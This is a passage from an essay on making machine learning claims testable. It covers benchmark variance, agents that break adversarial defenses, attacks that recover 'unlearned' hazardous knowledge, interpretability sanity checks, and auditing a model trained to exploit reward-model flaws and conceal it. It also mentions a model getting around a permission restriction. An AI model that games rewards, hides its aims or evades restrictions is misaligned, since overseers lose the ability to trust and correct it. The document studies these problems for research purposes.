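The older contrastive loss may be slightly better than MultiSimilarity on the bird pictures even though their intervals overlap, because the difference between them is 0.40 points with a margin of about 0.36. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs, so they can't be used to predict which method would do better on a fourth dataset. MultiSimilarity scores higher on the other two datasets in the table.

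FastAP did badly when Musgrave and colleagues trained it with batches of 32 images. When they repeated the bird experiment with batches of 256, it caught up with the other methods. FastAP's designers could fairly have objected to the first result, and designers of other methods can object to settings that the critics never varied.

Raising an old method's score is stronger evidence than failing to reproduce a new method's score. If a critic finds settings with which the contrastive loss scores 68%, its older, lower scores are no longer a reason to prefer a newer method. But a critic who gets only 63% from FastAP may have missed the right settings, as an attacker may miss an adversarial example.

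### A mathematics test with 30 questions

The same problems have returned with language models. Many papers in early 2025 reported that new training methods had made small models better at mathematics. A common test was AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters could shift its score by up to 8 points.

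The researchers then retested recently published models under standard conditions. Several teams had started from the same small model and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their improved scores all fell within the range that the original model produced without this training. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better, so the retest did not reject every claim.

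Single runs are nearly useless here. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 17 points. With ten runs of each model, which Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend as a minimum, the margin is still about 5 points. Establishing a difference of 2 points takes about 70 runs of each model, and even those runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions on the test.

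Authors whose models did badly could also give a reply similar to the one available to FastAP's designers. The seed experiments used the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, for every model. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found that temperature alone could change a score by up to 15 points, and they recommend using the best value for each model.

### Why a break takes less work

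A robustness claim rules out a specific result, such as more than 400 errors on 1,000 named pictures. Claims about average performance often rule out very little. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compared psychology with machine learning and concluded that researchers in both fields make claims that seem irrefutable "both by design and convention". If a psychologist predicts only that two things are related, critics have to argue that the relationship is exactly zero. Machine learning researchers rarely define the population behind a benchmark, so others usually cannot draw a second sample to test a score. Hullman and colleagues add that in the rare cases where researchers did try to collect a new sample, the original claims no longer held.

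Exaggerated claims of other kinds of improvement are hard to refute, but not impossible. Musgrave and colleagues discredited the comparisons with the contrastive loss, but they first had to decide what a fair comparison would be, and their opponents can dispute that decision. In a robustness paper, the designers have usually settled what counts as a fair test by stating the limit on the attack.

A critic who has a defense's trained model can also start attacking images immediately, because somebody else has already done the training. Musgrave and colleagues, by contrast, had to train 200 networks to find settings for one method on one dataset. For 14 methods and three datasets, that comes to more than 8,000 networks before the final runs.

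This depends on authors releasing code that runs, and often they don't. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 varied defense papers with public code but could get the code working for only 46 after a few hours' effort on each, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They stress that this does not make the other papers wrong. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used a program to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 33% came with code, data and a trained model. Another 44% lacked the trained model. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, report that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they examined.

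Complete code also helps a critic of a defense more than a critic of an average score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that releasing code and data does not by itself reveal whether test data leaked into training, how much the result depends on the seed, or how much tuning went unreported. These problems can make an average score misleading even when anyone can reproduce it. A critic with a saved adversarial example does not need to know how the model was developed, because the model gets the example wrong regardless.

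An incompetent critic is also more likely to wrongly refute an average-performance claim than a robustness claim. Someone who tunes a good method badly will get a low score and may publish a false refutation, whereas someone who attacks a robust model badly will usually fail to break it. A bug can produce a false break, as it did with "ensemble everything everywhere", but measuring how much the pictures were altered will reveal the error.

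### What agents can refute cheaply

Language-model agents, which can write and run code, now do some of this work. AutoAdvExBench measures how well they break defenses. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return copies altered within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on those copies is less than half its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of defenses that researchers had rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 37% of real ones.

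The difference comes largely from the state of the code. In the preprint, the best agent on real defenses broke 11 of 51. It failed to get 20 of them into a form it could attack, and could not make another nine usable for calculating gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. These agents used models that are now more than a year old, so today's would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that invented algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed the best existing ones.

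Attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defense and broke 13% of the real ones, so each success cost only about $4, not counting the hours people had spent getting the old code to run. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on the benchmark does not definitively break the published defense, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

Agents are much worse at refuting average-performance claims. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 NeurIPS papers and asked them to reproduce one chosen result from each. The highest success rates were 41% for papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% for those without the trained model, and 15% for those without code, where a different agent did best. If nearly all of these papers' results are correct, even the best agent fails to reproduce about 59% of correct results in the easiest group. Its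 failure is then at most 1/0.59, or about 1.7, times as likely when a result is wrong as when it is correct. A reader who was 90% sure of the result should still be about 84% sure after the agent fails.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which describes a replication agent called Faraday, draws a similar conclusion. Faraday failed to replicate several results that the researchers have good reason to trust, and the paper does not treat any of the agent's failures as a sign of a fundamental problem with the original research.

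It has also become cheap to check whether a published result holds up under different analysis choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that reanalyzed ten management studies for $28 to $96 each, with a median of $56 and about three hours of running time. But the paper cautions against treating the findings as automated verdicts, since an agent can make mistakes and a result that depends on one choice is not necessarily wrong. Someone still has to judge whether the agent's alternative analysis was reasonable.

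A short program can do most of the checking of an adversarial example. Automation has therefore made convincing refutations much easier to produce for robustness claims than for other claims, provided that the defense runs. For other claims, it has mainly made suspicions easier to raise. Salunkhe and colleagues mention that the organizers of a 2026 reproduction challenge for agents at ICML, another leading conference, re-verified every claimed falsification.

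### Easy to check, but often unchecked

Reviewers don't always catch false robustness claims before publication, even though these claims are relatively easy to expose. IEEE S&P accepted AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, both with mathematically impossible figures, after researchers had spent years publishing breaks and advice on evaluation. Carlini guesses that people don't realize how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. He writes that reviewers with no background in complexity theory would still ask for an expert if a paper claimed to prove P = NP, but that they aren't as suspicious of a new defense.

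Few people check after publication either. Carlini estimates that hundreds of researchers, perhaps thousands, could break such defenses, and he was surprised that dozens weren't competing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defense from a top security conference before he did. One reason may be that the work earns little credit. According to the AutoAdvExBench preprint, researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once.

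An unbroken defense may therefore be one that nobody has attacked seriously. The preprint identifies 1,652 papers that might propose a defense, and just over thirty published defenses that later work has shown to be ineffective. Some of the 1,652 are not about defenses, and many of the rest are variants of one another, but these figures still suggest that critics have broken only a small fraction, which does not mean that the others work.

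### Comparing error rates between fields

It would also be a mistake to conclude that research on defenses is unusually bad because critics have exposed so much of it. The share of a field's papers that somebody exposes as false depends on how many are false, how many of those somebody checks, and how often a check finds the error:

$$\text{exposed} = \text{false} \times \text{checked} \times \text{detected}.$$

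The table compares two invented fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a false main claim | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those that somebody checks | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those checks that find the error | 90% | 40% |
| Papers exposed as false | 13.5% | 2.4% |

Field B has twice as many false claims as field A, but counting only the exposed ones makes field A look more than five times worse.

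Attackers broke about nine in ten of the defenses in the two studies described earlier, while about half of the SCORE papers failed to replicate. This difference does not show that computer scientists are more careless than social scientists, because the attackers chose their targets and a worst-case claim fails under conditions where an average-case claim would hold. In metric learning, researchers published exaggerated comparisons with the contrastive loss for about four years before Musgrave and colleagues published their own comparison, so anyone counting exposed errors in 2018 would have thought the field's results were sound.

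Psychology looks bad partly because psychologists investigated their own research practices. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to reporting results selectively and 54% to inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Bell and Kampman suggest that machine learning researchers could easily run a similar survey. Without one, the lack of comparable admissions is no evidence that machine learning researchers behave better than psychologists.

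Easier checking will make this problem worse for anyone who compares fields or years. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an agent trying to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. These concerns came to light because an agent checked the papers, not because physics had got worse, and some may be mistaken.

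Hullman and colleagues are more hopeful about machine learning than about psychology, because machine learning researchers tend to respond to an exposed weakness with a new method that overcomes it. They call this a "cat and mouse" dynamic. Research on defenses only partly supports this view. Designers started using adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke every newer defense they examined.

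Official corrections are an even poorer guide to the number of errors. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found that 0.05% of papers in artificial intelligence and machine learning were retracted. They also cite a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using the original code and failed with 36.5% of them. Many of the papers that couldn't be reimplemented may be correct but badly described, and a reproducible result can still be misleading, so the true share of false results could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, or even above both.

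## Writing alignment and interpretability claims that can fail

Critics can test a robustness claim by looking for an altered picture that the model misclassifies, or check an average score by running the comparison again. It is less clear how to refute the claim that some part of a language model "represents deception", or that a model has no hidden goals. Such claims are common among interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their answers, and alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. Someone usually has to rewrite these claims before an experiment can count against them.

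### From a slogan to a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, rewrite one claim about "selective" neurons three times. Selective neurons are units in a network that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing, because "foundation" is too vague |
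| If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | Finding none, though some may exist by chance or do nothing |
| If accuracy depends on selective neurons, switching them off should lower it | No drop in accuracy |
| Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most | A drop unrelated to selectivity |

The bottom version also has a competing hypothesis, that a network might represent curves as a pattern spread over many neurons. If it does, removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

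The same approach works for other claims, in four steps:

1. Name the property in terms of something that people can measure.
2. State the range of inputs on which it is supposed to hold.
3. State what observation would count against it, with a number.
4. Say who may look for that observation, and what access they get.

The last step serves the same purpose as a threat model. An author who picks all the examples, like a designer who picks all the attacks, may leave out the ones that would show the claim is false.

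*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways claims about a model's internals fall short. Changing the supposed mechanism may affect several behaviors instead of one, it may have the expected effect on some inputs but not on similar ones, or a different mechanism may turn out to influence the same behavior. An author can state in advance that none of these will happen, and a critic can then look for them.

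### "This feature represents deception"

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{j} z_j \, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Each dictionary entry d_j is a feature, and z_j measures how active it is. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active, and if these are about lying, they may label the feature "deception".

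The label could easily be wrong. The feature might respond to the subject of lying, and so activate on an honest review of a spy novel. It might also track deception without affecting what the model does. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2017 study that found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later switched the neuron off, and the network could still judge sentiment almost as well. This refuted the idea that the network depended on that neuron, but was still compatible with the claim that the neuron tracked sentiment.

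A version that a critic could refute might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> In customer-service conversations, this feature is active on at least 80% of the model's statements that contradict its answers to neutral questions, and on at most 5% of its honest statements about lying. Setting the feature to zero at least halves the rate of these contradictions and changes the rate of other errors by less than a tenth. Anyone may test these claims on new customer-service conversations.

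The honest statements about lying act as a control. Coston compares such tests to a placebo because they check for an effect where there should be none. The restriction to customer service matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a "refusal" feature found in chats failed to carry over to ordinary web text. That result refuted a claim about the model in general, but a claim about chats could still be true.

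### Sanity checks on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods need a similar check. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence.

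In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's answer. As Leavitt and Morcos recount, many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the model's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the model at all. They looked right to people because people also pay attention to edges. The test refuted the claim that the maps that barely changed show what a model has learned, but it did not count against methods whose maps did change.

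Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked words activated the feature. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, the scores fell to near chance, so the test did not give everything a high score.

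The result refutes the inference from a high average score to learned features. It doesn't show that trained networks have no such features, and Heap and colleagues maintain that some features clearly come from learning. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where p_t is the share of the activity that falls on word t. A feature that responds to one word has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it tended to stay low. The description score missed this difference because "active on the word *bank*" is an easy description to get right.

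In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version, every dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This version reconstructed 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder, and its features scored 0.88 for description accuracy, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well as the normal autoencoder on causal editing, which tests whether researchers can make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French.

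That baseline is less random than it sounds, because its entries can learn a good deal within the limit. An entry at the limit, with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations used here typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

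A stricter baseline, which fixed the dictionary entries at random directions, did worse on two measures. Reconstruction fell to 58%, and the causal editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for a normal autoencoder. But the baseline and the normal autoencoder both scored 0.70 on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a text's topic. One reason may be that the dictionary has 73,728 entries. If a meaningless entry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching "deception" by luck, about 74 will match. Researchers should therefore choose a feature on one set of texts and test it on another.

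Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. They present their results as a critique of the measures, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. That is fair, because an autoencoder that clearly beats the random baselines would pass the check.

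### "This circuit explains the behavior"

A circuit is a set of parts inside a model that supposedly work together to produce a behavior. To test such an explanation, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. Suppose that a model judges whether sequences of parentheses are balanced, and that a researcher claims one part only checks whether a sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. The test then proceeds as follows:

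1. Run the model on a sequence.
2. Replace that part's activation with its activation on another sequence that also starts with an opening parenthesis.
3. Replace the activations of parts that supposedly don't matter with their activations on random sequences.
4. Do this throughout the model at once, and measure how much worse its answers become.

With L for the loss, which is higher the worse the answers are, the share of performance that survives is

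$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where L_shuffled is the loss when the correct labels are randomly shuffled. If the explanation is complete, the result should be 100%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model of this type. It claimed that two of the model's components check that a sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims described how these components get their information. The model kept 88% of its performance when one of these claims was added, 84% when the other was, and 72% when both were. These losses refuted the claim that the description was complete, but Redwood Research could reasonably say that the description was mostly right.

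A second test examined induction, where a model that has seen "Harry Potter" earlier in a text predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". The simple account of how a small language model does this preserved only 35% of the model's performance. An account that allowed information to flow along additional paths preserved 86%. Part of the improvement may have come from weakening the claim, because each additional path rules out some swaps. An explanation in which every detail matters to every part would permit no swaps and would score 100% without explaining anything. The percentage is therefore informative only if readers also know what the explanation rules out.

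Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot show which one a part of the model responds to. If one part of a model produces an answer and another sometimes suppresses it, an explanation that leaves out the suppressing part can look complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that would lower its score most.

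Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches in very small models have found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior. Removing one part of a model may also have no effect because another part takes over. A testable claim would be that, on parenthesis sequences of up to 40 symbols chosen by a critic, the circuit preserves at least 90% of performance, while random circuits of the same size preserve less than 20%. Finding a second circuit would not refute this claim, only the stronger claim that the first circuit is the sole explanation.

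Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's designers, later commented that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research. He doubts anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and thinks researchers should instead test whether their methods help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of how small models do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

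### Has the model forgotten or does it just not answer?

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. As evidence that it worked, they usually show that the model then does badly on questions about the subject. But the model could also do badly because training suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge. For one leading unlearning method, further training on ten unrelated examples recovered most of that knowledge. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

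Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this into a general test. They let an attacker retrain a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten, then tested it on other supposedly forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy on these other facts, though it should not have helped if the information was gone.

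These attacks refute the claim that the methods removed the knowledge. The developers could still claim that someone who can only ask the model ordinary questions is less likely to get an answer. That narrower claim may be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers, but not for one that people can download and retrain.

It can also be hard to say what a model was supposed to forget. Rando and colleagues point out that the same content may appear in many parts of a language model's training data, so deleting the effect of one document may not delete the information in it. A claim about unlearning should state which facts the model is supposed to have lost and how much retraining an attacker is allowed to do.

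### "This model does not pursue hidden goals"

A model's outputs are only indirect evidence of its aims. A model may give a false answer because it is confused, is playing a role or is following a hint in the prompt. Even a thousand honest answers don't rule out a goal that the model has had no reason to act on. To predict behavior from a goal, a critic also needs assumptions about what the model believes and can do, so Duhem's problem applies here too.

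In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. For example, the psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language. When Terrace studied the videos, he found that Nim was largely imitating his teachers. This undermined the claim about sentences, though Nim had learned to get things by signing.

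A striking transcript of a model that seems to plot against its users is an anecdote in the same sense. It shows that the model can produce such text in that situation. To show that a goal caused the text, researchers need a comparison in which the goal would lead to different behavior.

Suppose that a developer worries that a model secretly aims for high ratings. The claim that it has no such goal could become:

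> Across 4,000 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a dishonest answer would earn a higher rating, the rate of dishonest answers differs by less than 2 percentage points. Auditors with access to the model's weights and training data have also searched for two weeks without finding a goal of this kind, using methods that have found at least nine in ten planted ones.

If about 5% of the answers are dishonest in each version, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so even an observed difference of half a point would leave the claim undecided. With 4,000 pairs, the margin is about 1 point. The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original because it covers only one goal.

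In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) show how to measure the skill of auditors. They trained a language model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One document claimed that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is better evidence of a general aim than a single odd recipe would be.

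Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective. Its failure refutes the claim that any competent team will find such an objective, but Marks and colleagues could still claim that auditors with more access can.

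If a similar team found nothing in another model, we could calculate how reassuring that is in the same way as for a failed attack on a defense. If auditors find three in four hidden goals and never report one that isn't there, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the model having no hidden goal, and a reader who started at 50% should be 80% sure that it has none. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with any detection rate from about 19% to 99%, so the reader could end up anywhere from 55% to 99% sure. The experiment also involved only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so it can't show how often auditors would report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

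### Planted flaws and natural ones

The auditing game, like the binarization test for attacks on image classifiers, uses a planted flaw so that the testers know the right answer. A goal that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one, or may leave different traces.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behavior that nobody had planted. Their program searched a model's responses for unexpected behavior, such as an odd coding mistake. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and sampled the model's answers again to see which edits changed the behavior. AI agents predicted whether a given edit would change it. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games with specially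 trained models, but none of them improved the predictions here. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictors.

Success on planted flaws therefore does not guarantee success on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, partly because most of the behaviors studied were simple, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. But they concede that finding no benefit in simple cases is not encouraging for cases that are harder to check.

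Their paper gives an example of a claim that needs rewriting. A report might say that a model regarded getting around a restriction on its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have done it had it regarded the action as illegitimate, so a better claim would be that the model stops when the prompt makes clear that the action is forbidden. Researchers can test that by editing the prompt, though it may be hard to make the prohibition clear without changing anything else.

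### When the testable claim is the wrong one

Restating a claim precisely can change its meaning. Coston describes an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud in Britain. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to observe, so officials instead counted any welfare claim with an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Anyone could have checked how well the algorithm predicted inaccuracies, but a good result would not have shown that it detected fraud.

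The rewritten claim about deception has the same weakness. A model may contradict itself because it is unsure, so a feature could pass the test by tracking uncertainty. A feature that tracks deliberate lies very well could also fail the test if most contradictions are not lies. If a critic refutes the rewritten claim, its author can fairly reply that "deception" meant something else, but should then propose a better test.

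One safeguard is to ask, before running the test, whether both sides would change their minds if the result went against them. Another is to use several measures that would fail for different reasons. For the claim about deception, researchers could give the model a fact and then instruct it to lie about that fact, so that nobody has to guess what information it has. That would show whether the feature tracks instructed lies, though perhaps not lies the model tells without being told to.

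### Leaving room for exploration

Researchers would learn less if every observation had to meet these demands from the start. Someone who has just noticed that a feature is active on passages about lying doesn't yet know which inputs matter or what number to predict. Any threshold they named would be a guess, and a failed test would mostly show that they had guessed badly. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and recommend it as a starting point for testable hypotheses. They add that an interpretability method may simply suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test in another way.

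Demands for testing should begin when somebody wants to rely on a result. "This feature is often active on passages about lying, and we have not tested whether the model uses it" is a good report of exploratory work. A company that wants to cite the feature as evidence that its model is honest needs the stronger claim that the model uses the feature, and should let outsiders try to refute it.
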